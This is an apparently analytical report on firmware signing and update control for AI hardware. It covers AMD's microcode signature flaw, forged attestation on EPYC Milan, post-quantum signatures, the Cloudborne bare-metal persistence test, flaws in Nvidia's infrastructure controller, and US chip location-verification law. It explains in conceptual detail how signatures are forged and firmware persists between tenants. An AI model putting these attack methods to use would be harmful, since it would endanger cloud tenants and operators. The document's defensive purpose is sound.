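Spare keys do not help if an attacker can produce a valid signature without a private key. In February 2025 Google researchers disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2024-56161, in how AMD processors check microcode updates. As in the acceptance rule, the processor hashes the public key that comes with an update, then the update itself. Both steps are secure only if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

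AMD used CMAC, which is not such a function. CMAC allows two parties who share a secret key to check that nobody has altered a message between them. It divides the message into blocks m₁, m₂ and so on, and combines each with the result so far:

cᵢ = Eₖ(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ)

Here Eₖ is encryption with the key k, ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and the last c is the result, apart from a small adjustment to the final block. The result is unpredictable only to someone who doesn't have k. Anyone with k can see every intermediate value and run the encryption backwards, so they can alter the message and then calculate a correcting block that restores the original result. An ordinary hash function has no secret key and is designed so that seeing the intermediate values does not help anyone make such a forgery.

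Google's explanation, quoted by Solar Designer (2025) in *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, describes two kinds of forgery. Without needing AMD's private key, the researchers created new public keys with the same hash as AMD's and a microcode update that matched the signature on a genuine one.

They did need the key k, which every processor has to contain to carry out the check. Extracting it from one chip exposes every chip that uses the same key. AMD had made this even easier by using an example key from a NIST publication in processors from its first Zen generation to at least the fourth. Solar Designer argued that the example key was not the real mistake, because Google apparently had the key before recognising where it came from. That seems right, because a secret key might have made the attack take longer to develop but would still have been inside millions of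 processors.

### Access and repair

An attacker needs administrator control of the host itself to load forged microcode. Google's advisory, which Solar Designer reproduces, specifies access from outside a virtual machine. A cloud customer would normally not have this access, but the cloud operator or an intruder on the host would. The microcode also disappears at the next restart, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug*, unless something loads it again.

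As a demonstration, Google made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. Programs use random numbers to create encryption keys, so a hidden version of this change could be very damaging. Correctly written software would reject the output of Google's version because it marked each result as invalid. AMD had received no reports of real attacks, according to a June 2025 advisory from the server maker MiTAC, *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*.

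Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in December. The two companies planned to keep the flaw secret until February, but ASUS mentioned the fix on a motherboard support page in January. Google held back its full explanation and tools until March to give operators time to update.

Because AMD could not change the code built into its processors, it released microcode that replaces the checking routine with one based on a secure hash function. It also updated the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor that starts first, so that the new routine is in place before the main processor can load anything else. According to AMD, customers of its confidential computing service can confirm the repair from an attestation report. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products in April 2025.

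Most servers get the repair through a boot firmware update from the server's maker. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), named after the flaw, warns that an operating system update alone is not enough. A server with old boot firmware cannot load microcode in the new format, so until its operator updates the firmware, it has to stay on the last compatible release, from October 2025, and misses every later microcode fix.

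### Why the flaw matters for GPUs

Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's confidential computing depends on the host processor to protect data before it leaves for the GPU. On AMD servers, SEV-SNP provides that protection. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes it as treating the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, as an adversary. SEV-SNP encrypts each customer's memory with keys the hypervisor never has.

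Malicious microcode could undermine this protection from inside the processor. A customer's prompts, and any model weights passing through the virtual machine, are in the host's memory before the GPU driver encrypts them for transfer. An attacker could access them there without tampering with the GPU. The GPU's attestation report would still be genuine because the GPU's firmware would be unchanged.

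Customers therefore need two reports, one from the host processor and one from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes checking both on a system with an Intel host processor. Customers still need the host's report with newer GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, and that Blackwell encrypts both. This added encryption does not protect data that is still on the host.

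The flaw may also have affected some accelerators directly. A vulnerability database's entry for the related CVE-2024-36347 lists AMD's Instinct MI300A, which combines GPU and CPU cores in one package.

### Forged proof of a repair

On EPYC Milan, a customer may not be able to trust the report that confirms the repair. AMD designed these reports so that old firmware could not pass itself off as new. The key that signs them comes from a secret seed, which the processor hashes repeatedly. In simplified form,

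sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

where sᵥ is the seed for firmware version v, and the highest version, 255, has the root seed. Firmware can calculate the seeds of earlier versions by hashing its own, but it cannot reverse the hash to get a later one. An attacker who takes over version 3 can therefore sign reports for versions up to 3, but not for version 10.

Shen and Qin defeated this scheme by obtaining the root seed, starting with a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021. Milan's permanent code checked the signature on the encrypted firmware but not on the decrypted code, so someone who changed the decryption key could change what the processor ran. Later firmware avoided the flaw, but Milan doesn't prevent its bootloader from being rolled back, so an attacker who can write to the flash memory, for example through the BMC, can reinstall the old version.

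That gave Shen and Qin control of the Secure Processor with old firmware. The chain of hashes should have limited what they could do with it, but while the processor blocked reads of the fuses that contain the root seed, it did not block writes to fuses. In one attack, they wrote the hash of their own key into a blank area reserved for a custom root key. They could then sign firmware numbered version 255 and receive the root seed.

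With the root seed, a dishonest operator could run flawed firmware and show customers a report for the repaired version. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on the flaw it had already disclosed. This is not very reassuring, since Milan machines can always return to the flawed firmware, and AMD's main protection against that was the chain of hashes that Shen and Qin broke. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, though, and found that later generations also check the decrypted code.

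### Moving to new signature methods

A new RSA key would not protect firmware from a large quantum computer, so manufacturers have to replace the signature method, which is harder than replacing a key. If a chip's permanent code can verify only RSA signatures, no update can change the method it uses for its first check.

The UEFI Forum has a draft plan for Secure Boot. Yao and Brogan (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, expect some software to carry two signatures during the change, one made with RSA and one with a newer method such as ML-DSA. Under the present rules, a machine that has blocked the RSA signature must reject the whole file, even if the other signature is good. The draft would have the machine check in this order:

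1. Reject the file if its hash is on the forbidden list.
2. Otherwise, accept it if its hash is on the allowed list.
3. Otherwise, accept it if any one of its signatures is allowed and not forbidden.
4. Otherwise, reject it.

Adding a second signature lets old and new machines run the same file, but it does not make the file harder to forge while a machine still accepts RSA alone, because an attacker who could break RSA would leave out the second signature. The second signature protects a machine only if the owner has removed the old RSA keys or the machine requires both signatures.

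Size is another obstacle. A mid-level ML-DSA signature is 3,309 bytes, compared with 384 for 3,072-bit RSA, and the certificates are larger too. The draft would save space by storing hashes of certificates. It would also make firmware reject key types it cannot use, because current firmware may accept such a key and then fail to verify anything with it.

One proposal would let the holder of an existing key exchange key add another without the Platform Key. Operating system companies could then renew their keys without waiting for every computer maker. The drawback, which the 100,000-device example illustrates, is that a thief with one such key could add more, and only the holder of the Platform Key could delete them.

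### One-time keys

Hash-based signatures are an alternative that depends only on a secure hash function. The US National Security Agency recommends two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, for firmware. Both are built from keys that the signer must use only once. The reason is easiest to see in Lamport's scheme, the simplest of this kind.

To sign a 256-bit hash, the signer creates 256 pairs of secret numbers and publishes the hash of each number. For each bit of the message's hash, the signer reveals the first number in the corresponding pair if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare them with the published values. To sign a different message, a forger needs numbers the signer kept secret.

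If the signer uses the same pairs for a second message, the two hashes will differ in about 128 places, and the forger will have both numbers for each of those places. A forged message then has to match the signed ones only in the other 128 places, which is still too many to match by trial and error. After four signatures, only about 32 places remain. A forger could match those by trying about 4 billion variations of a malicious image, which is easy for a computer. LMS and XMSS use more compact one-time keys that lose their security faster, so reusing a key even once is a serious failure.

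Both schemes combine many one-time keys under a single public key. A tree with 20 levels gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, signatures, which is plenty for firmware releases. The signer must keep an accurate record of which keys it has used, because each is safe to use only once. If a company restores its signing system from a week-old backup, the system could reuse keys from the past week. Two offices with copies of the same private key could also use the same one-time key. A newer standard, SLH-DSA, needs no such record, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long.

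### The warnings of late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA that AI agents had found with guidance from human experts. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one bypasses older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. The firmware checks described earlier use longer keys, 3,072 bits on Nvidia's newer GPUs and usually 4,096 on Supermicro's BMCs, so the announcement is no reason to think that either is broken. It matters more for old controllers and network equipment with a 1,024-bit key in permanent memory. Owners may have to isolate or replace these devices.

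Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the basis of ML-DSA, at the end of the same month. A panel of cryptographers found that the new attack does not break ML-DSA but expected the attack to improve, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). On 3 December, NIST said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident in its standards.

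US officials also urged a faster move to post-quantum methods that week because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries affect firmware signatures until the details are public.

For firmware, the urgency depends mostly on how long a device will stay in use. A forged firmware signature is useful only while some device still accepts it, whereas an eavesdropper can record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later. An operator who plans to retire a server in 2029 can probably rely on 3,072-bit RSA until then. But the permanent code in a chip that goes on sale in 2027 and runs until 2040 will have to stay secure for 13 years. The safest design for such a chip would require two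 signatures based on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and a hash-based scheme, so that a breakthrough against one would not be enough to forge an update.

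## Cloud providers' control over firmware updates

On a rented server, the cloud provider decides which signed firmware to install and when. Customers generally cannot install boot firmware updates themselves, and most servers received the fix for AMD's microcode flaw through such an update. The provider usually doesn't hold the GPUs' signing keys, so it can choose only among releases Nvidia has signed.

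### The path of one update

On 28 July 2026, Nvidia released security fixes for its BlueField and ConnectX network cards, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026). Up to four organisations can affect when such a fix reaches a rented server.

Nvidia writes and signs its cards' firmware, so it decides what a fix contains and when to release it. It could delay a fix or decline to write one for an older card, but it normally can't make anyone install the fixes it releases.

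If a company other than Nvidia built the server, that company usually tests Nvidia's new firmware with the server's other parts and packages it for its own tools. The server maker can withhold the package, but it can't alter Nvidia's code without invalidating the signature. Nvidia's *Firmware Updates*, a guide for operators of large fleets, treats the server maker's support site as the final authority on which package to install and how to recover from a failure.

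Server owners can get stuck between Dell and Nvidia when they need support. In a thread on Nvidia's forum titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for a financial customer's Dell GPU servers asked whether a driver fix was mandatory on a network with no outside connection. Dell's support staff had sent the poster to Nvidia, but the poster had no Nvidia support licence.

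The cloud operator has the widest choice, since it can install a fix at once, test it for a month, skip it or go back to an older release. It can also force an update by restarting the server through the BMC. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), whose contributors include engineers from Google, Microsoft and Facebook, gives the device's owner the right to decide who may update it. A separate update key authorises changes to the device's list of accepted firmware signers. On devices built this way, a cloud company that held this key could remove a signer it no longer trusted.

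Tenants can read Nvidia's bulletin and the server maker's release notes, but these don't show which firmware version is on the server they have rented.

### Virtual machines, bare metal and owned servers

A cloud provider that rents out virtual machines keeps control of the host and gives the tenant part of it, often including whole GPUs. In bare-metal rental, the tenant gets the entire server and runs their own operating system directly on it. An AI developer with its own data centre acts as the operator.

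| | Rented virtual machine | Rented bare-metal server | Developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses BMC and boot firmware | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Who chooses the GPU firmware that comes with the driver | Usually the tenant | Usually the tenant | Developer |
| Can the user delay an update? | Sometimes, for a limited time | Often, until a restart or the end of the rental | Yes |
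| What the user normally learns | Maintenance notices | Maintenance notices and some version numbers | Whatever the vendors disclose |

A bare-metal tenant's ability to delay firmware updates may depend entirely on the provider's software. Nvidia Infrastructure Controller (NICo), a program that many GPU clouds could use to manage their servers, updates a rented server only if somebody restarts the server with a particular option, according to NVIDIA's *FAQs* for the program. But the operator still controls the power and the BMC, so nothing in the hardware stops it from updating the firmware without the tenant's consent.

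Owners of data centres have more control than tenants but still rely on suppliers to tell them about problems. Chamorro and Weekly, in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, describe how a trusted vendor told Cloudflare, which runs its own servers, about critical flaws in BMC software across its fleet. Cloudflare could then decide how to respond, whereas a tenant with the same information could only have asked the provider what it planned to do.

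### Cloudborne

Providers stop tenants from changing firmware mainly to protect the next customer who rents the server. In 2019 Eclypsium tested whether one customer's firmware changes would remain on a server when it passed to the next customer, and called this attack Cloudborne.

The test used SoftLayer, IBM's bare-metal cloud. TechRadar's *Researchers compromise bare-metal cloud servers* quotes Eclypsium as saying that it first chose SoftLayer for convenience, then noticed Supermicro hardware that it already knew to be vulnerable. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) describes what the team did:

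1. It rented a server and recorded the serial numbers so that it could recognise the machine later.
2. It installed BMC firmware that differed from the genuine version by one harmless bit, and created an extra BMC user account.
3. It returned the server to IBM, which prepared it for another customer.
4. It rented the same server from a different account.

IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra user account from the BMC but had not replaced the altered firmware. Eclypsium also found that the BMC's administrator password did not change between customers. A real attacker could have left a back door in the firmware to use against the next tenant.

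IBM responded that it would reinstall factory firmware on every BMC before giving a server to another customer, even if the BMC already reported the latest version. It would also erase the BMC's logs and generate new passwords. IBM rated the problem as low severity, a rating Eclypsium disputed.

According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access on the morning of 26 February, despite the reported reflashing. This does not necessarily mean IBM's repair failed. IBM had promised to reinstall the firmware between customers, so a server Eclypsium was still renting might not have gone through the new process yet.

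Other cloud providers probably had the same problem as IBM. John Loucaides, an Eclypsium vice president, told Data Center Knowledge that it could happen at any cloud provider, and Threatpost reported that providers often failed to reinstall firmware when they took a server back from a customer. Eclypsium had a commercial reason to describe the problem as widespread, but it had also demonstrated the problem on a major cloud.

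The risk applies directly to AI because many developers rent whole GPU servers for speed. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* points out that providers reclaim these servers and give them to new tenants, much as SoftLayer did.

Reinstalling the firmware through the BMC might not remove a determined attacker's code, because malicious BMC firmware can fake a successful update. Checking the version number is not much more reliable, since Eclypsium's altered firmware could have kept the genuine one. The provider needs a way to read and rewrite the firmware without relying on the BMC.

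### AWS and Azure

Amazon Web Services (AWS) controls firmware updates with its own hardware, called Nitro. According to AWS's 2022 description of the design, a security chip on the motherboard controls access to the memory where firmware is stored. A separate card, which the tenant cannot reach, controls that chip. The card checks the motherboard's firmware before it lets the main processor start, and every later firmware change has to go through the card. A bare-metal tenant can therefore have complete control of the main processor but cannot rewrite the motherboard's firmware.

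Microsoft announced a similar chip, Cerberus, in 2017 and shared the design through the Open Compute Project. Cerberus sits between the processor and the firmware's flash memory, and accepts only firmware on a list that the platform's owner has signed. Microsoft can therefore reject a firmware image even if the original vendor signed it correctly. Microsoft also says that Azure checks measurements of a host's start-up before the host may run customers' work.

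| | AWS Nitro | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate control hardware | Nitro card and security chip | Cerberus chip |
| What stops a tenant from writing firmware | The security chip blocks the write | The chip blocks unauthorised writes |
| Provider's approval of other companies' firmware | The Nitro card approves changes | A signed list of allowed firmware |
| Rollout | In stages, starting with few machines | In stages, starting with few machines |
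| What an ordinary tenant can verify | Little of the above | Little of the above |

The published designs do not show that every GPU server in either cloud has all these protections, or that the protections cover every drive and power supply in a server.

These companies' statements also vary in strength. In its service terms, AWS promises that its staff have no technical means of reading customers' content on Nitro servers, and a customer could take AWS to court for breaking this promise. It covers only access to content and doesn't commit AWS to installing a particular firmware fix by a particular date. Most statements about firmware are weaker because they describe a design or an internal procedure. IBM's *How well do you know your hypervisor and firmware*, for instance, describes IBM's virtual server cloud as "designed for secured cloud computing" and security as typically a responsibility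 shared by provider and customer, and a customer can't test either description.

Some smaller providers have tried to take over more of the firmware. *Leaping Ahead with OpenBMC*, by Truong and Weiss, describes the bare-metal provider Equinix Metal's interest in open-source BMC firmware. A provider that builds its own BMC firmware doesn't have to wait for the server maker to package each fix, but if it also signs that firmware, it has another key to protect.

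### Nvidia Infrastructure Controller

Companies that cannot design their own control chips can use Nvidia's software. Nvidia's *What is NICo?* describes NICo as a free, open-source system for running bare-metal GPU data centres, aimed at Nvidia's cloud partners and other operators. It runs on a cluster of at least three machines in the data centre and manages boot and BMC firmware, the passwords that protect it, the BlueField DPUs and the network boundaries between tenants.

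NICo also puts a great deal of update authority in one place. It can update switches, power equipment and whole racks as well as servers. According to *Firmware Updates*, a request for a batch of racks applies to every rack at the site unless the administrator narrows it. According to NVIDIA, version 2.1 adds phased site-wide updates, with each phase limited to a share of the eligible racks. Automatic host firmware updates are off unless the operator turns them on.

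When a tenant leaves, NICo erases the drives, resets network equipment and moves the server off the tenant's networks. NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* includes "firmware integrity revalidation" in this sequence, and a new attestation check if the operator has enabled attestation, which is off by default. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* specifies that the operator should verify that the firmware matches the site's default version, and should reinstall the whole firmware bundle only if the site's policy requires it.

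A version check would detect an old release installed by a tenant, but it might not detect a repeat of the Cloudborne test. NICo reduces the risk earlier by locking the boot settings and blocking the tenant's operating system from communicating with the BMC. Both measures are sensible, but they have to hold for the whole rental if the operator doesn't reinstall the firmware afterwards.

Operators can also bypass the cleaning process by forcibly removing a stuck server, which may leave the tenant's operating system running, according to NVIDIA's *Force deleting and rebuilding NICo hosts*.

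### The September 2026 vulnerabilities

Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in NICo on 22 September 2026. The worst, CVE-2026-65113, was a hard-coded credential, a login secret built into the software and identical in every installation. It scored 9.8 out of 10, which normally means that an attacker needs only a network connection to the program. Five other flaws were high severity and eight were medium. These 13 flaws included a critical function that required no login, weak certificate checks and ways to inject commands into the database or operating system.

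The flaws affected all versions up to 1.9, and Nvidia told operators to move to version 2.0, which appears to have come out on 31 July, more than seven weeks before the disclosure. So operators who updated promptly were already protected, but anyone who compared the old and new code during those weeks could have found some of the flaws.

NICo had a similar problem earlier. NVIDIA's *NICo Debug Web UI* records that version 0.7.0 removed a hard-coded login from the administrators' web page. CVE-2026-65113 probably involves a different credential, since the flaws disclosed in September affected versions up to 1.9. Removing the old login left the page with no authentication unless the operator set it up. Version 2.1 turned authentication on by default.

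What an attacker could do with the credential depends on which part of NICo it gave access to. If it gave full administrator control, the attacker would have most of the operator's power over the site. NVIDIA's *BMC and Out of Band Setup* lists what NICo needs to be able to do through each server's BMC, including restart the server, switch Secure Boot on or off and update firmware.

| Target | What the attacker could do without a signing key | What would still stop them |
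|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Withhold fixes, or install old releases that the GPU accepts | Nvidia's signature, for any new code |
| BMC and boot firmware | The same, or install altered firmware if the check is flawed | A sound signature check |
| The DPU's operating system | Replace it, if the DPU's Secure Boot is off | Secure Boot on the DPU |
| The host's operating system | Restart the server from a different one | Confidential computing, for data in protected memory |
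| Availability | Turn off or misconfigure much of the site | Separate power controls and working backups |

The DPU is the most worrying entry because it enforces the network boundaries between tenants. NVIDIA's *DPU Lifecycle Management*, which describes NICo before version 2.0, lists the DPU's Secure Boot as off by default. With this default, NICo turns off Secure Boot on the card because the installation image has no signature the card would accept, then installs the card's operating system over the network. An attacker who controlled NICo could supply a different operating system. NVIDIA's signature would still protect the card's lower-level firmware, but the attacker could interfere with tenants' traffic without changing that firmware.

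NICo's own file checks would not help much either. In version 2.1, each entry in its firmware catalogue gives a file's location and, optionally, a checksum. A checksum can detect a damaged download, but somebody who can edit the catalogue can replace the checksum along with the file, so protection against tampering has to come from the signature check on the device.

A stolen Nvidia signing key would be worse than a compromised copy of NICo in one way, since the key could work on GPUs in every cloud. Each operator runs its own copy of NICo, usually on a private network, and an attacker would have to reach each one. At a single site, though, control of NICo might be more useful than the key, because NICo can deliver firmware to every machine there.

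### What a tenant can check

A tenant can check some of a server's firmware without trusting the provider. On a confidential virtual machine, the tenant can refuse to send model weights until attestation reports from the host processor and the GPU both show acceptable, recent firmware. On bare metal, the tenant can also request a report from the GPU, and may be able to read the boot measurements in the server's security chip.

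None of these reports normally covers the BMC, the switches or the power supplies. The provider also has good reason to hide the BMC from tenants, since a tenant who can reach it may be able to attack it. Hiding it protects the next tenant, but it also prevents the current tenant from checking what the previous one left behind.

To reduce this problem, Mosayyebzadeh, Rudolph and colleagues (2019) built Bolted, a prototype bare-metal cloud that lets tenants choose how much to trust the provider. A cautious tenant can run their own service to check a server's firmware before the server joins their private network, while other tenants can avoid the extra overhead. The Open Compute Project's specification supports a similar arrangement for individual devices by letting the owner add their own certificates. In a cloud, the provider owns the devices, so tenants can do this only if the provider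 lets them.

Everything else is a matter of contract. A developer who plans to put valuable weights on rented servers could ask the provider to commit to:

- reinstalling BMC and boot firmware between tenants through hardware that the tenant cannot control;
- installing critical fixes within a fixed number of days;
- giving notice before a firmware change, with the old and new version numbers;
- turning on attestation and sharing the results, including those for devices that the tenant cannot query; and
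- reporting any intrusion into the system that delivers updates.

A contract can entitle a tenant to compensation after a failure, but it does little to help the tenant detect one. A tenant who never learns that an attacker changed the BMC's firmware has no reason to make a claim. The last two commitments are therefore probably more useful than a general promise to keep the servers secure.

### When to install a critical fix

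Providers have a strong case for installing critical fixes quickly. In August 2026 runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and other makers. Its scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Once a flaw is public, attackers can look for machines that still have it. But an update may also slow the network, change the GPUs' behaviour or stop a server from starting, which is a concern for a customer in the middle of a long training run.

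Suppose a provider has 1,000 GPU servers, 800 of them rented, and somebody discovers a critical flaw in the servers' BMCs. One customer, who rents 400 of the servers, wants two weeks to test the fix.

| Day | Event | Servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The BMC's supplier publishes the flaw and a fix | 1,000 |
| 10 | The server maker releases its own package | 1,000 |
| 12 | The provider finishes testing on 10 idle servers | 990 |
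| 14 | The provider has updated the other idle servers and notifies tenants | 800 |
| 21 | The provider's deadline for rented servers | 0, or 400 if the customer gets an extension |
| 28 | The customer finishes testing and accepts the update | 0 |

The extension leaves 400 servers vulnerable for another seven days. If the chance of a successful attack on the customer is 0.1% a day, the chance over those seven days is about 0.7%. Suppose also that the untested update has a 5% chance of stopping the customer's work on all 400 servers for a day, and that testing would prevent this. With eight GPUs per server at $3 an hour each, a lost day costs about $230,000, so testing saves $11,500 on average.

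The extension is then worth it only if an attack would cost less than about $1.6 million, because 0.7% of $1.6 million is roughly $11,500. An attack on a university's experiments might cost less than that, but the theft of a leading AI model's weights would surely cost far more. The percentages are guesses, and the daily risk would be much higher if criminals were already exploiting the flaw. Under most plausible assumptions, though, a developer with valuable weights should want the fix sooner.

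The calculation also leaves out other customers. If the flaw lets an attacker move from one server's BMC to the rest of the management network, a customer who delays the update puts every other customer on that network at risk. A provider should be much less willing to grant an extension for such a flaw than for one that affects only the customer's own servers. It can hardly grant one at all when customers' virtual machines share a host.

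The better solution is for the customer to test earlier. The provider could have given it a few updated servers on day 12, when the provider's own tests finished, leaving nine days before the deadline. In the example, the longest delay happens before the customer is involved, during the ten days the server maker takes to prepare its package. The provider could reduce the danger during that time by cutting off network access to the BMCs.

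The provider's own limits can cause an even longer delay. An example configuration in Nvidia's guide to NICo allows five machines to update at once, during a nightly window of four hours. If each update takes two hours, the provider can update ten servers a night and would need 80 nights for the 800 rented servers. The guide also shows a limit of 10% of machines, but NICo applies whichever limit is lower. Low limits make sense for routine updates because a bad release can disable only a few machines before somebody notices. For a critical fix, the operator would have to raise the limits, preferably after the first small batch had restarted successfully.

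In one compromise, Microsoft lets Azure customers with dedicated hosts postpone many host updates for up to 35 days, then installs them anyway. That limit is generous for a routine release but too long for a flaw like the one in the example, so a contract should set a shorter limit for critical fixes.

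## Government demands on chip vendors' update authority

A government can press a chip vendor to sign new firmware, whereas a cloud provider can only choose among releases the vendor has already signed. Since 2025, US lawmakers have tried to make chip companies check where their exported AI chips end up. Some researchers have proposed going further, with firmware that stops a chip from working unless an outside authority keeps renewing its permission. In 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over fears that its chips already contained similar controls, which Nvidia denied.

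### The Chip Security Act

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a buyer in a permitted country can resell them. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the smuggling as large-scale. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

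Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to expose this trade. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that it would make export controls more effective. The original text, published by the U.S. Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every covered chip. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version, by a vote of 42–0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), who says they have no legal experience, compares the two versions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

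| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a basic security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| What the mechanism has to do | Verify the chip's location | Show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable |
| Deadline for a rule on reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Deadline for assessing enhanced mechanisms | One year | Two years |
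| Commerce's power after the assessment | Must require suitable enhanced mechanisms | May require them, within two more years |

The March version allows any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled" mechanism, or a physical one. A firmware update could satisfy it, but so could periodic audits at the buyer's data centre, which need no change to the chip. Commerce would choose between them. Rehman objects that operators who know when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips in or out beforehand, and argues that inspections should be random.

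The basic requirement is only to detect diversion, so chips do not have to stop working in the wrong country. The power to require enhanced mechanisms is more open-ended, and a future administration could conceivably use it to demand something stronger.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports only that Scott had signalled support. The final text was due within days. If it keeps the March deadlines and becomes law in December, Commerce would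 have until December 2027 to require basic checks, and enhanced ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

### How a chip could prove where it is

The most demanding option in the bill is a "ping". A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key that never leaves the chip, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds and signing takes s of them, the chip's distance in kilometres is

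d ≤ 100 × (t − s).

Suppose a buyer says its GPUs are in Singapore. A server there gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, of which signing took 1, so the GPU is at most 200 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the signal alone would need 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make light travel faster. (A radio link would be faster than fibre, so a careful verifier would allow for distances half as large again.)

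Without the signature, a smuggler could send a GPU to China and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to respond in its place. If that computer forwarded the request to the GPU, the response would arrive late.

A late answer doesn't prove smuggling, since an honest operator may have a slow network. Each millisecond of unexplained variation in signing time also adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to about a third of a millisecond in fibre. That is easily accurate enough to tell Singapore from mainland China, but not to tell one building from the next.

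GPUs that support attestation can already sign a random number, so host software could run this check without new firmware. An update from Nvidia could make it quicker and more convenient.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia has since made customers use a tool that does much the same thing, which is better evidence about feasibility than either statement.

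The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a different objection, that mandatory location checks would create vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. The risk depends on how location is checked. An audit adds no code. A program that reports to an outside server gives attackers one more thing to exploit, and firmware that obeyed outside commands would be much more dangerous than either.

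### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a less powerful GPU that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and agreed to allow it again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip.

The regulator published no technical evidence, such as suspicious code, a circuit analysis or a record of an incident. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who, it said, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Lawmakers had made such calls, and Reuters had reported in May that Foster wanted rules both to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. But these proposals were not evidence that the H20 contained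 such features.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. On 5 August David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have had access to the device, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Days after the post, a social media account linked to Chinese state television repeated the charge that the H20 could have a remote shutdown function.

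Nvidia's evidence was not much better than the regulator's. Its denial and its good argument against kill switches do not prove that its chips have none, and outsiders can't inspect most of the firmware to check. But the burden of proof was on the regulator, which made the accusation, and it is close to impossible to prove that a complicated chip contains no hidden function.

Nvidia denied that the H20 had a kill switch, but even if that was true, Nvidia could still sign an update that added one. The denial did not address China's more reasonable worry, which was about Nvidia's power to sign updates for every GPU it sells.

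In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location, initially for Blackwell GPUs. Installation was optional, and Nvidia said the software could read data from the GPUs but not control them. This was consistent with what the company had said in August, because the tool ran on the customer's machine with the customer's agreement.

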